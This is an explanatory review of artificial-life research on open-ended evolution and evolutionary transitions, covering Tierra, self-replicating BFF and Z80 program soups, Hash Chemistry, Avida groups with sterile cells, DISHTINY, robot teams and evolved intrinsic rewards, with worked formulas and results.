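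In a more recent simulation, groups formed and divided without a leader and without being programmed to reproduce. Le, Watson and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Collective Reproduction via Evolving Neuronal Flocks*, gave each simulated animal a small neural network that controlled how it moved among its neighbours and avoided predators. Each animal could also act as a soldier or a worker, and predators turned back when they met three or more soldiers. Animals with enough energy had offspring with slightly altered networks. In the run that Le and colleagues describe, the animals formed a ring, which grew and split in two, and the new ring later split as well.

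Drops of water also grow and split, so division alone does not show that the rings meet Lewontin's requirements. Evidence from one trait counts against heredity, which is one of those requirements. The proportion of soldiers fell as the first ring grew but stayed steady in its offspring. Le and colleagues attribute this difference to the second ring's safer surroundings. They may be right, but then the trait came from the environment and not from the parent.

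### How much restraint the parts needed

West and colleagues found that active repression of competition played only a minor role in many transitions. This is a problem for Stewart, who intends his theory to cover all transitions. A manager would have little competition to restrain in a clone, though it might still be useful as a coordinator, like the person at the hub in the card experiments.

Stewart's theory is more plausible when the partners are unrelated. Turney quotes the biologist Angela Douglas, who observes that many symbioses "are not associations of equals" and that one organism often controls many of its partners' traits. A legume acts much like a manager when it rewards its cooperative bacteria. But the two have not become one individual, so this kind of control can sustain cooperation without completing a transition.

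The connectionist account fits the finding more easily because it needs no repression, but the same is true of West and colleagues' own explanation, relatedness. Watson, Levin and Buckley reply that relatedness explains why members cooperate once they interact mainly with relatives, but not how that pattern of interaction arose. They also point out that some planarian flatworms reproduce by splitting and accumulate genetic differences among their cells, yet still develop and behave as single animals. In experiments, disrupting the electrical signals between cells caused cancerous growth without any genetic change, and restoring the signals sometimes reversed it.

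These cases are good evidence that existing bodies depend on the relations among their cells. They are weaker evidence about how bodies began, because flatworms inherited a working system of signals from their ancestors. The cells of slime moulds also signal to one another, yet they have never become permanent bodies. Relatedness offers an explanation for that difference, but the connectionist account does not yet have one.

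## Whether evolution inside a computer stays open-ended

A new level can only form in a population that keeps evolving for long enough. Populations of programs often change quickly at first and then settle, after which a longer run brings only small variations on what is already there. Life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for about four billion years, and researchers in artificial life have spent decades trying to find out what their programs lack.

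### What counts as open-ended

*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that there is still no full consensus on a definition of open-ended evolution. *Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers at a 2015 workshop in York stopped looking for a single definition and separated the observable signs of open-endedness from the mechanisms that might produce it. They grouped the signs into two kinds. One is continuing adaptive novelty, which includes new adaptations, new kinds of organism and new levels of organisation. The other is continuing growth in complexity, either of the most complex organisms or of the interactions among them. On this view, a single major transition, however important, doesn't make evolution open-ended, because novelty has to keep appearing.

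*An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* simplified the list but required new entities to be "interesting", a word it describes as vague. Some such word is needed because endless novelty is easy to produce. Alastair Channon gives the example of a population of strings of ones and zeros in which longer strings have more offspring. Nothing interesting happens in this population, even though the strings can lengthen forever and each new record length is an adaptation.

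Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, put an observer in place of the word. The observer watches a system produce a series of things and uses those seen up to time *t* to predict the one that will appear at time *T*. Let *L*(*t*, *T*) be the expected error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

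- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later time *T*′ > *T* with *L*(*t*, *T*′) > *L*(*t*, *T*).
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, *L*(*t*′, *T*) < *L*(*t*, *T*).

Novelty means that something harder to predict always lies further ahead, and learnability means that watching for longer always improves a given prediction. A television showing random static lacks novelty, because nothing surprises the observer once they have learned that all patterns are equally likely. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels lacks learnability, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

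The conditions for open-endedness are weak enough that a random walk meets them. Suppose a walker steps left or right at each toss of a coin. An observer's best guess is that the walker will stay where it was last seen. If the error is the squared distance from that guess, the expected error for toss *T* after watching *t* tosses is *T* − *t*. After ten tosses, the expected error is 10 for toss 20 and 20 for toss 30, so the walk meets the novelty condition. If the observer watches five more tosses, the expected error for toss 20 falls to 5, so the walk also meets the learnability condition. Hughes and colleagues could reply that an observer with no interest in the walker's position would measure error differently, since in their definition the choice of error measure expresses what the observer finds interesting. That reply is consistent, but the earlier difficulty then recurs in choosing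 the measure.

Hughes and colleagues also judge open-endedness over an observer's time horizon. They call AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, open-ended over a month, because it kept surprising people with new skills for about that long in training before the novelty levelled off. The large models of 2024 were not open-ended for any observer who could learn their fixed training data. That argument doesn't cover systems that keep gathering new data, such as agents that rewrite and test their own code.

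AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, meets the definition even though it only plays Go. Meeting the definition is therefore little evidence of new levels of organisation, which are a separate kind of novelty in the York list.

### A measure and its blind spot

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, measured evolution by how long its products last. The researcher first decides what to count as a component, for example a genotype (a particular version of the inherited code). Each component gets a counter *a*ᵢ that goes up by one for every time step it survives. If *D* components are present at time *t*, the total and mean activity are

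*A*(*t*) = Σ *a*ᵢ(*t*),  *Ā*(*t*) = *A*(*t*)/*D*(*t*).

Three genotypes that have lasted 50, 20 and 2 steps have a total activity of 72 and a mean of 24. But a useless genotype can last many steps by luck. Bedau and colleagues therefore ran a "neutral shadow" alongside the simulation, a population with the same number of births and deaths at the same times but parents picked at random. If genotypes in the shadow often last 20 steps, only the survival of the 50-step genotype is evidence of adaptation.

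Evolution counts as unbounded if diversity grows without limit, new components keep passing the shadow's threshold, and mean activity stays bounded. The fossil record met this standard when the components were families of organisms, but Echo, a simulation in which agents fight, trade and mate, did not. The comparison was not quite even because the fossils had no shadow, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils was well adapted.

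Geb, Channon's world of agents with small evolving neural networks, later passed the test, although its agents' behaviour became harder for people to make out as evolution went on. So the measure might be detecting adaptation that people can't see, or counting changes of little interest.

The computer scientist David Ackley raised a more serious problem at York. Because the researcher chooses the components beforehand, the measure can't detect a major transition. Suppose that a thousand kinds of program settle into fifty kinds of team, and that the teams start to reproduce as wholes. A count of the kinds of program would stay at a thousand, or even fall if the teams then made some of them redundant. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) describes one remedy, which is to start with general measures and follow them with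 measures designed for the particular system. This remedy works only if somebody has already noticed what to look for.

### Tierra and other worlds that settled

In 1953, the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran what may have been the first experiments on artificial evolution. His organisms were numbers in a row of cells. Each number copied itself to a cell as many places away as its value, and collisions produced mutations. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes how groups of numbers formed that reproduced as a pattern, along with parasites that could copy themselves only beside a host. Evolution did not stay open-ended when the same rules applied everywhere, but it continued for longer when different patches of the world had different rules.

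Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, is the best-known case. Its organisms are short programs in a simple machine language, and they share one block of computer memory. Ray wrote the first one by hand. It copied itself instruction by instruction into free memory, and the copy then ran as a separate program. Copying was imperfect, and the system removed old programs when memory ran short. Ray set no goal for the programs.

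In Tierra, programs could read their neighbours' code as well as their own. Parasites soon evolved that had lost their copying instructions and ran a neighbour's instead. They were shorter than their hosts and so quicker to copy, but they needed hosts nearby. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) calls Tierra's dynamics "limited but interesting".

Every run eventually produced only neutral new variants, meaning ones that were no better or worse than the old ones. Tierra never went through the activity test, but a similar system called Evita did, and Evita's diversity was bounded.

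A likely reason is that few improvements remained once Tierra's programs were good at copying themselves with fewer instructions, exploiting other programs and resisting exploitation. Avida gives its programs more ways to improve by rewarding calculations with extra running time. Early analyses found that fitness in Avida's standard environment kept rising with no sign of a limit. But rising fitness doesn't establish open-endedness, because a population can keep getting better at the same few tasks.

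Some participants at York thought that worlds like these might just need more time and space. Others were convinced that something essential was missing.

### Why researchers suspected missing levels

The computer scientist Wolfgang Banzhaf argued that the parts at any one level can combine in only so many ways, but that the number of combinations grows enormously with each level if combinations can themselves become parts. Suppose there are ten kinds of part and an organism consists of any three, with repeats allowed and order ignored. There are 220 such organisms. If three organisms can join into a larger one, there are about 1.8 million of those, and one level further up there are nearly a billion billion. Evolution could therefore keep finding new things for as long as anyone watched, with only ten kinds of part and a few levels. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor,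 2019) built on Banzhaf's work to distinguish evolution that explores a fixed space of possibilities from evolution that expands or transforms the space.

Results from Geb suggest that making the world bigger helps little on its own. The complexity of its most complex agents grows only logarithmically with the size of the world and of the agents' networks, so each doubling in size adds the same amount of complexity. Channon and colleagues describe achieving faster growth as the main challenge for the field, and a continuing series of major transitions as one promising way to do it.

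Ackley and the biologist Guillaume Beslon both considered transitions the most important part of open-endedness, but they also saw a limit, because each new level has fewer, larger individuals. In a small population, a useful mutation is less likely to spread, and after enough transitions a finite world would hold one enormous individual with nothing to compete against. Ackley therefore asks only that a system can be scaled up, so that adding memory or space raises any limit it reaches.

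All this made a lack of transitions a plausible explanation for why artificial worlds stagnate. It did not show that adding transitions would end the stagnation, and workshop participants disagreed about whether known mechanisms could explain transitions.

### Hash Chemistry

Hiroki Sayama designed a model based on the argument from combinations. In most artificial worlds, the programmer has to specify what makes an organism successful, which is hard to do for organisms nobody has thought of. Sayama used a hash function, a standard piece of software that turns any data into a number. The number looks random, but the same data always produce the same number. The function can therefore score one particle or a cluster of ten thousand, and a larger cluster always has a chance of scoring higher than any before it.

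In the original version, *Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution* (2018), particles moved into groups, and groups multiplied or vanished according to their scores. Larger groups evolved, and new types of group kept appearing even though the number of particle types was finite. Control experiments indicated that selection was responsible. But a group was only a set of particles that happened to be close together when the program checked, and nothing protected it from being split at the next check.

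*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews and extends a later version that gives groups a clearer identity. The world is a square grid, and an organism is any set of filled cells that touch. The program picks two filled cells at random, scores the organisms they belong to, and copies the winner over the loser, with some cells mutating or dying in the process. This version seemed to combine adaptation, diversity and unlimited growth.

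Much longer runs gave a different result. On grids up to 300 cells wide, organisms stayed at two or three cells for all 20,000 steps, although no rule limited their size. Room for larger organisms is evidently not enough to make them evolve. The number of distinct patterns still kept rising. In the standard set-up a cell can have any of 1,000 types, so a row of three cells can be filled in a billion ways, and the count of new patterns can rise for a very long time while nothing larger or more organised evolves.

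On grids 320 to 400 cells wide, between half and seven-tenths of the runs went the other way. One structure grew to tens of thousands of cells and took over nearly all the copying. It did not win by scoring well. On these grids, average scores tended to fall as average size rose. Horiguchi and Sayama trace the takeover to how the program picks contestants. An organism that occupies a share *x* of the filled cells takes part in a contest with probability

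1 − (1 − *x*)²,

which is 2% for an organism with 1% of the cells and 19% for one with 10%. Larger organisms get more chances to copy themselves, which makes them larger still.

No giant had appeared on the smaller grids because their edges cut off parts of any growing structure. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges to remove the border, a giant appeared in 29 of 30 runs, even on grids where none had appeared before. It always filled about 65% of the space. They compare this with how larger organisms may have secured more resources in real evolutionary transitions, and leave open whether the similarity goes deeper. The similarity is limited under the tests used for living things, because the giant is not a union of organisms that used to reproduce separately and its size comes from a sampling rule.

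Horiguchi and Sayama got livelier results with a different change to the rules. They let some contests depend on the particular pair of opponents, so that A could beat B, B beat C and C beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. The variety of patterns was greatest when about 40% of contests worked this way. When all of them did, no pattern could build on its success and organisms stayed small. Restricting contests to neighbours helped organisms grow, because different regions could then evolve separately.

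### Self-copying programs from random code

Hash Chemistry copies the winners itself, and Tierra began with a program that Ray had written. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used neither built-in copying nor a hand-written starting program. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In their language, BFF, ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. Some instructions move two pointers along the string, some raise or lower a byte by one, some form loops, and two copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's. All other byte values do nothing when they run.

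In each round, the system joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as a single program of 128 bytes, and cuts it in half again. A program can overwrite itself or its partner during the run. Nothing rewards any particular behaviour. But if a program S happens to copy itself over whatever partner F it meets, then

S + F → 2S,

and it can spread through the soup.

To detect when self-copying programs took over, the researchers measured how varied the individual bytes were, in bits per byte, and subtracted the number of bits per byte left after compressing the whole soup. Random bytes carry 8 bits of information each and can't be compressed, so the difference is zero. A soup full of copies of one program made up of 64 different bytes has 6 bits of variety per byte but compresses to almost nothing, so the difference is close to 6. In about 40% of 1,000 runs, the difference jumped within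 16,000 rounds as self-copying programs took over. This also happened without background mutation, and the researchers concluded that self-copying programs arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

Two of the researchers revisited that conclusion with new colleagues in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They point out that compression reveals a replicator only after it has taken over, so they built a detector that checks each program directly. It runs the program beside random partners, passes the copy on for five generations, repeats this on several separate strings, and checks whether the results agree in at least 48 of the 64 bytes. The detector let them compare the soup with random guessing.

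| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

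The soup beat uniform guessing by a factor of about six, but guessing did much better than the soup when it drew from a mixture richer in instructions. With ten instructions among 256 values, a uniformly random program contains two or three instructions on average, compared with 32 for the richer mixture. The value 64 also helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program apart, as an exact copy requires.

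For a closer comparison with the soup, Knierim and colleagues also tried changing existing programs a little at a time, at about the rate at which bytes change in the soup, instead of starting from scratch with every guess. This was slower than drawing new programs, but with the best mixture it still needed only 1.9 million tests when each byte had a 1-in-200 chance of changing.

The soup made its own bytes more suitable without any information about which ones were instructions, whereas the two richest mixtures relied on people who knew the language. Still, a hand-made mixture did much better than the soup's own, so interaction was not an especially powerful way to search.

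Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators had to be built from smaller pieces that had already been copied together. They cancelled any interaction that would have assembled pieces above a set complexity limit. Replicators still appeared but no longer took over, so they needed interaction to spread but not to arise. They appeared somewhat later under a low limit and much later when the limit ruled out copying altogether.

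The new results matter for the idea, which goes back to Barricelli, that new organisms arise when simpler ones merge. Ashford and colleagues mention the 2024 experiment as part of a revival of interest in that idea. Given the new results, BFF is no longer evidence that merging is needed to create replicators, but this doesn't count against merging in biology. Knierim and colleagues still think that exchanging genetic material is a powerful source of novelty in biology, though they no longer regard BFF as a good model of it.

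### When copying and problem solving evolve together

The takeover of a soup by copies of one program is a major change, but little may follow it, as in Tierra. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, also gave their programs problems to solve. The programs used the machine language of the Z80, a real microprocessor with no multiplication instruction. The world held 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, divided among 32 niches. Each niche had its own polynomial, and a program passed the test by computing that polynomial correctly for three random inputs.

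Passing the test did not earn a program any offspring. It only raised the chance that the program would meet a partner, from 0.3 to as much as 1, and the program then had to do the copying itself. Slow solutions lost some of the benefit. A program that used *k* of the 512 permitted steps met a partner with probability

1 − 0.3 × *k*/512,

so one that took 128 steps had a probability of 0.925.

The first successful replicators were long chains of instructions that copied two bytes at a time. They filled all 32 bytes and left no room for anything else, and the number of solved problems fell as they spread. Later replicators copied a whole block of memory with a single instruction. These needed only a few bytes, and the number of solved problems rose after they took over. They would have taken over eventually even without the problems, because they survived mutations better, but selection for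 solving problems made it happen faster. When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copying instructions, a more complicated loop evolved instead, and it took over consistently only when there were problems to solve.

In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to behave differently during tests than during meetings with partners. Part of the processor's memory held the input during tests and was always zero during meetings. These programs checked this value and stopped early during a test, which saved steps without interfering with their copying.

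Evolution solved hard problems only when niches could exchange programs. Cicala and colleagues got the best results when 5% of meetings were with partners drawn from the whole world. With no exchange between niches, programs solved only the simplest polynomials, and at 50% they did worse on the harder ones than at 5%. Giving a single problem the entire world of half a million programs didn't help. Such populations solved at most the 15 easiest problems, even when nearly correct answers earned partial credit. As Turchin's argument from combinations would lead us to expect, evolution reached complicated programs through simpler ones that already worked, and mostly failed when it had to find them directly. The result also fits Barricelli's observation that evolution lasted longer in a patchy world.

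As a control, Cicala and colleagues had the system copy programs automatically. This left all 32 bytes free for calculation, and programs solved more of the hard problems. When copying had to evolve, solutions to the same problem descended from a wider range of niches, even after allowing for different mutation rates. Built-in copying is therefore better when the only goal is to solve problems. Letting copying evolve is worthwhile for studying how reproduction itself changes.

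Evolution in this world was still limited, because people had chosen all the problems and programs had only 32 bytes of space. With 64 niches, some programs computed sixth-degree polynomials, but they did so by packing the calculation more tightly into the same space. Programs also had no way to solve a problem jointly, so a group could not gain anything by dividing the work.

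## Building group-level selection into software and robots

Some experimenters have given programs or robots a reason to work together, and often a way to form new groups. Whatever the experimenter supplies did not evolve, so the value of each result depends on how much of the higher level was built in from the start. The table lists the experiments from the most built-in help to the least.

| Experiment | What marked out a group | How new groups arose | What evolved |
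|---|---|---|---|
| Robot teams | The program assigned members | The program dealt out new teams each generation | Foraging, and sharing or keeping food |
| Learning agents | The program chose the players of each game | The program drew new groups | Internal rewards that led to cooperation |
| Avida groups | Separate compartments | The program moved one organism to another compartment | Division of labour, sterile cells |
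| DISHTINY | An inherited tag | A cell gave its daughter a new tag | Sharing, restraint, cell suicide, ways of budding |
| Simulated flocks | Nothing | Rings of animals split | Rings that grew and split |

### Robot teams

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule that helping spreads when *rB* > *C*, where *r* is relatedness, *B* is the benefit to the recipients and *C* is the cost to the helper. Biologists can rarely measure these costs and benefits in living things, but a programmer can set them in a simulation. In each simulated team, eight small robots pushed food items to a white wall. A neural network with 33 adjustable connections steered each robot and determined whether it kept or shared the reward for an item. Keeping the reward added *C* to the robot's own score. Sharing it added *B*/7 to each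 teammate's score and nothing to the robot's own.

The researchers set relatedness by cloning. For example, in a team with six copies of one robot and two unrelated robots, a randomly chosen robot and teammate are clones in 30 of 56 cases, so *r* is about 0.54. The researchers tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and evolved 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations. Sharing became common whenever *r* was greater than *C*/*B* and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, robots shared about half their items on average, but populations drifted to very different levels of sharing.

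Derivations of Hamilton's rule often assume that mutations have small effects, but the rule held here even though many had large ones. In the two treatments that the researchers examined, more than 40% of single mutations changed a robot's performance by over a quarter. The experiment did build in another assumption, that the value of a shared item never depends on whether anyone else shares. It therefore provides little evidence about tasks in which several helpers achieve more together than they would separately.

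These teams had no offspring. Robots with high scores contributed more genomes to the next generation, and the program recombined those genomes and divided them among 200 new teams. The experiment therefore shows when members of a group will help one another, but not how a group could become an individual.

An earlier study, *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009), compared selection of single robots with selection of whole teams. Teams of ten robots collected small tokens, which one robot could push, and large tokens, which needed at least two. According to *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, a small token earned a point only for the robot that pushed it, whereas a large one earned a point for every robot in the team.

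The program chose parents by lottery, with the chance of winning proportional to the score. If teammates were clones, it made no difference whether robots or teams entered the lottery, because the chance of passing on their shared genome depended on the team's total score either way. If teammates were unrelated, selecting single robots favoured those that pushed small tokens for themselves, while selecting teams favoured teams that moved large tokens. Under team selection, however, the program picked a parent at random from the winning team, so an idle robot was as likely to become a parent as its busiest teammate.

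Waibel and colleagues found that the best combination depended on how much cooperation the task required. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that when small and large tokens were both available, unrelated robots evolved to push the small ones, while related robots evolved to push the large ones even though this lowered their own scores. Team selection can also produce specialists. In *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, simulated robots evolved to divide up a foraging task when only the team's overall performance counted, although nobody had split the task into parts.

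### Learning agents with a shared reward

Some agents also learn during their lives. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, so evolution can act on what the agent finds rewarding. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind explored this with two games in their 2018 paper *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. In one, five agents eat apples that grow only if one of them leaves the orchard to clean a river. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent does best if another agent cleans. In the other, apples grow back more slowly where few are left, and greedy agents can eat them until none grow back.

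Each agent learned from the sum of two rewards, one from the apples it ate and the other from a small network inside the agent, whose inputs reflected how well all five players were doing. In a slower outer loop, evolution copied and mutated these reward networks. An agent could therefore inherit a network that made cleaning rewarding.

When each agent had its own reward network and the program grouped agents at random, cooperation did not evolve. An agent whose reward network favored cleaning left more apples for the others, which then outscored it. Cooperation evolved when the program grouped agents that had been about equally cooperative. It also evolved in random groups when all five agents received the same reward network. That network came from a separate population, in which a network's success depended on its group's total score.

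A shared reward network is a shared control in Heylighen and Campbell's sense, since it gains nothing when one agent carrying it exploits another. But Wang and colleagues decided in advance that the group would share a network and that the network's score would be the group's total. The networks reproduced and evolved, while each group lasted only one game.

### Groups in separate compartments

In these Avida experiments, groups have offspring. Each group lives in a compartment with room for 25 organisms. When a group has done enough, the system clears another compartment and starts a new group there. The compartments are an ecological scaffold, like the glass vials in the bacterial experiments.

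In *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms*, Goldsby (2011) started new groups in two ways, one of which, used for groups of unrelated organisms, copied every member of a successful group exactly. She rewarded groups for having one leader and 24 followers but gave individual leaders a bonus. Groups with few leaders and many followers still evolved. In another test, she set targets of between two and 20 different roles. Groups generally reached the target, but without selection among groups, even the best had only seven roles.

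Goldsby's system copied every member of a team, much as developers do when they copy a whole team of AI agents. The result shows that selection among such teams can outweigh selection among their members. It can't show how a team comes to resemble its parent, because copying every member guaranteed the resemblance.

In the other version, a single organism founded each new group, so its members were clones. They could divide the work only by responding to one another or to their surroundings, which is one of the solutions Watson, Levin and Buckley describe. Goldsby used these groups to test whether a time penalty for switching tasks leads to specialisation. Each of the nine logical tasks gave access to its own limited resource, and a group reproduced after collecting a set amount. Whenever an organism changed tasks, it lost 0, 25 or 50 cycles of processor time.

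She measured division of labour by mutual information, which is how much an observer learns about the task being done from knowing which organism is doing it. Let *p*(*i*, *t*) be the share of all work that consists of organism *i* doing task *t*, and let *p*(*i*) and *p*(*t*) be the overall shares of that organism and that task. Then

*I* = Σ *p*(*i*, *t*) log [*p*(*i*, *t*) / (*p*(*i*) *p*(*t*))].

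If two organisms each split their time evenly between two tasks, every *p*(*i*, *t*) is 1/4, every fraction is 1, and *I* is zero. If each organism does only one task, different from the other's, the fractions are 2 and *I* is log 2. The table gives the averages over 50 runs of each treatment.

| Resources a group needed to reproduce | No switching cost | 25 cycles | 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
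| 250 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

In the middle row, groups performed five or six kinds of task at every switching cost, so higher scores mean that members had become more specialised. In the bottom row, switching costs made much less difference because groups specialised even without them. The compartment started with only 900 units of resources, so these groups had to wait for more to flow in. They gained by collecting every kind of resource at once, which requires members to do different tasks at the same time. The experiments therefore support both switching costs and the speed of working in parallel as causes of division of labour.

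To find out how clones chose their jobs, Goldsby ran knockouts, replacing instructions with ones that do nothing. Most groups that performed the logical tasks depended on messages, and without them division of labour typically fell to zero. In a different environment with 25 numbered roles, groups relied on position. One genome multiplied an organism's row number by five and added its column number, so the organism in row 2 and column 3 took role 13. This method filled 24 of the 25 roles without communication.

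In the same line of experiments, some specialists passed their results to neighbours, which used them to perform harder tasks. Goldsby later described a colony that could perform seven kinds of task, although its members could perform only one kind when alone. She sees this as a shift in autonomy from the member to the colony. However, the members were clones, so each still carried the instructions for all seven. They had come to depend on their neighbours' messages without losing any code, so their dependence was less permanent than that of bacteria which have lost genes inside a host.

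### Damaging work and sterile cells

One explanation for why most cells in an animal are sterile is that the work of keeping a body alive damages DNA, so a body does better if some cells do this work while others keep an undamaged copy of the genome. *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) tested this idea with 400 Avida groups that competed for space.

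Cells earned resources for their group by performing nine logical functions. One was harmless, but performing any of the others gave every instruction in the cell's program some chance of mutating. A cell could also run an instruction that made it sterile, so neither it nor its daughters could found a new group. When a group had enough resources, the system picked one of its fertile cells at random to found a new one.

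Sterile cells remained rare when work did no damage. When the chance of mutation was 0.00075 per instruction, about 72% of cells became sterile, and these did 99% of the damaging work. Sterile cells performed an average of 64 damaging functions each, compared with 0.6 for fertile cells. At ten times that mutation rate or more, sterile cells were less common, because the damaging functions ruined a cell's program so quickly that groups evolved to avoid performing them.

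The origin of this arrangement is puzzling because a fertile cell that takes on damaging work endangers the group's descendants, while a sterile cell that does no extra work brings no benefit. Goldsby and colleagues traced the ancestry of the evolved groups and found that some fertile cells first took on most of the work, which already protected the other cells, and only later became sterile. In 29 of 30 populations, messages helped determine which work each cell did.

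The researchers then blocked the intermediate stage by spreading the damage evenly over all fertile cells, regardless of which had done the work. Only about 6% of cells became sterile. This is strong evidence for the proposed route, because the work was as damaging as before and the only change was that dividing it unequally no longer had a benefit.

Goldsby and colleagues also created cheats by removing the sterility instruction from some cells in the evolved groups. The cheats spread at first because they could now become founders. But groups that descended from them passed on more damage, and the cheats eventually died out. Selection within groups and selection between groups acted in opposite directions, as the Price equation allows. Founding each group from one cell kept selection within groups weak.

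Sterile cells also let groups perform functions they otherwise rarely could. In a harsher environment, where some functions did more damage than others, sterile cells evolved in 27 of 30 populations, and 24 of these evolved to perform the most damaging function. When the researchers prevented sterility from evolving, only three of 30 did. The tradeoff was that groups with sterile cells aged faster. Late in life, they collected resources at a median of 18% of their rate when young, compared with 40% for groups that could not evolve sterile cells.

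The division of labour between working and reproducing cells evolved, but the researchers supplied the compartments, the single founder, the rule for starting new groups and a ready-made instruction for becoming sterile. Like Turney's fused patterns, these groups never had to evolve a way of reproducing.

### Groups without walls

*Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System* (Moreno and Ofria, 2021) describes DISHTINY, a system without compartments. Its cells live on one shared grid and collect a resource. A cell can use up a unit of the resource to place a daughter on a neighbouring square, destroying any cell already there. The parent either passes on its group tag to the daughter or expels her with a new one. Cells can tell whether a neighbour has the same tag, and can send it messages or resources. Because every new tag starts with one cell,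 no further rule is needed to make a group's members relatives.

Moreno and Ofria tested four treatments that combined two choices. Cells had either one group tag or two, with the second tag allowing small groups to exist inside large ones. Resources either reached all cells evenly or came in waves that medium-sized groups could harvest best. In all four treatments, cells gave more to members of their group than to outsiders, even when those members were not immediate relatives. Cells inside a group also reproduced less than those at its edge, which benefits the group because a cell that reproduces in the interior usually destroys another member.

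Sharing and restraint evolved even when resources were spread evenly and being in a group brought no extra income. Moreno and Ofria suggest that reliable recognition of relatives may be enough to produce some features of a higher-level individual, provided that cells compete for space and don't mix much. However, the recognition was unusually reliable because a cell could inherit a tag or receive a random new one but could not forge another group's tag, whereas living things have to evolve ways of recognising relatives and can be deceived.

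Groups evolved several ways of reproducing. Some budded repeatedly and kept cooperating with their offspring. In others, new groups formed at the parent's edges and soon replaced most of it. In a strain with what Moreno and Ofria call a burst life cycle, new groups formed inside the parent and replaced it.

To test whether striking patterns were useful, the researchers ran contests between intact strains and copies with one ability knocked out. The burst strain won all 20 contests against a copy that could not produce new groups and all 20 against one that could not regulate its genes. Other strains won all 20 against copies that could not send messages, share resources or sense how much their neighbours had. In one strain, messages made sharing less even. This probably helped because a cell needs a full unit of resource to reproduce, and 18% of cells had that much with messages, compared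 with 6% without. But one strain grew in an elaborate pattern that gave it no measurable advantage.

Cells in two strains often killed themselves, accounting for 2% of deaths in one strain and 15% in the other. Against copies that were incapable of suicide, the first strain won 18 of 20 contests and the second won all 20. A strain evenly matched with its copy would win at least 18 of 20 contests only about once in 5,000 such sets. The original strains did about as well against copies in which cells died at random at the same rate, so the benefit depended on which cells died and when.

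One would expect cell suicide to evolve if selection favoured the group over the cell, but Moreno and Ofria note that it can also evolve through ordinary selection for helping relatives. The contests show that these abilities helped a strain to spread, but not that the groups themselves had heritable differences.

Moreno and Ofria still supplied part of the life cycle themselves. They made groups age because established groups had a large advantage over new ones. Cells in an old group first lost the ability to add members and, soon afterwards, to harvest the waves. Moreno and Ofria call this rule "heavy-handed" because it forces groups to die and be replaced. A rule of this kind may be needed, since the bacterial mats' group-level adaptations decayed when few mats died.

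In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) followed one DISHTINY population through 101 three-hour rounds of evolution and recorded ten distinct body forms. They measured complexity by counting the instructions whose removal made a strain less fit, and adaptation by having the most common genome of each round compete against the previous round's population. Novelty, complexity and fitness often did not increase together, and sometimes changed in opposite directions.

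Moreno and colleagues chose this population from 40 because its groups had an unusual lopsided shape, so we can't use it to estimate how often novelty, complexity and adaptation diverge. It does show that they can diverge, so a new kind of body in an artificial world may be neither more complex nor better adapted than the one it replaces.

### Organisation that nobody selected for

Le and colleagues evolved simulated animals that formed rings without compartments or tags. But the animals' neural networks only adjusted the strength of built-in rules for keeping a distance from neighbours, matching their direction and moving towards them, so they did not have to discover how to form a flock. The built-in rule for predators also made it safer to stay together.

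*In silico transitions to multicellularity* (Solé and Duran-Nebreda, 2014) describes two older models in which a lot of organisation appeared with even less selection for it. In one, Paulien Hogeweg evolved simulated embryos whose cells stuck to one another more or less strongly. Selection favoured only embryos with many cell types, regardless of shape. The embryos still evolved to bud, stretch and fold layers of cells around one another, because cells that differ in stickiness sort themselves into patterns.

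Kunihiko Kaneko and colleagues used no selection. Each of their simulated cells contained a randomly chosen network of chemical reactions, took up chemicals from its surroundings, and divided when it had accumulated enough of certain ones. In many cases the cells went through regular chemical cycles. As a cluster grew, its identical cells first synchronized and then drifted into different states, and the exchange of chemicals between neighbours stabilized these states. Some clusters formed rings of different cell types, and one regrew its ring after the researchers removed a quarter of it.

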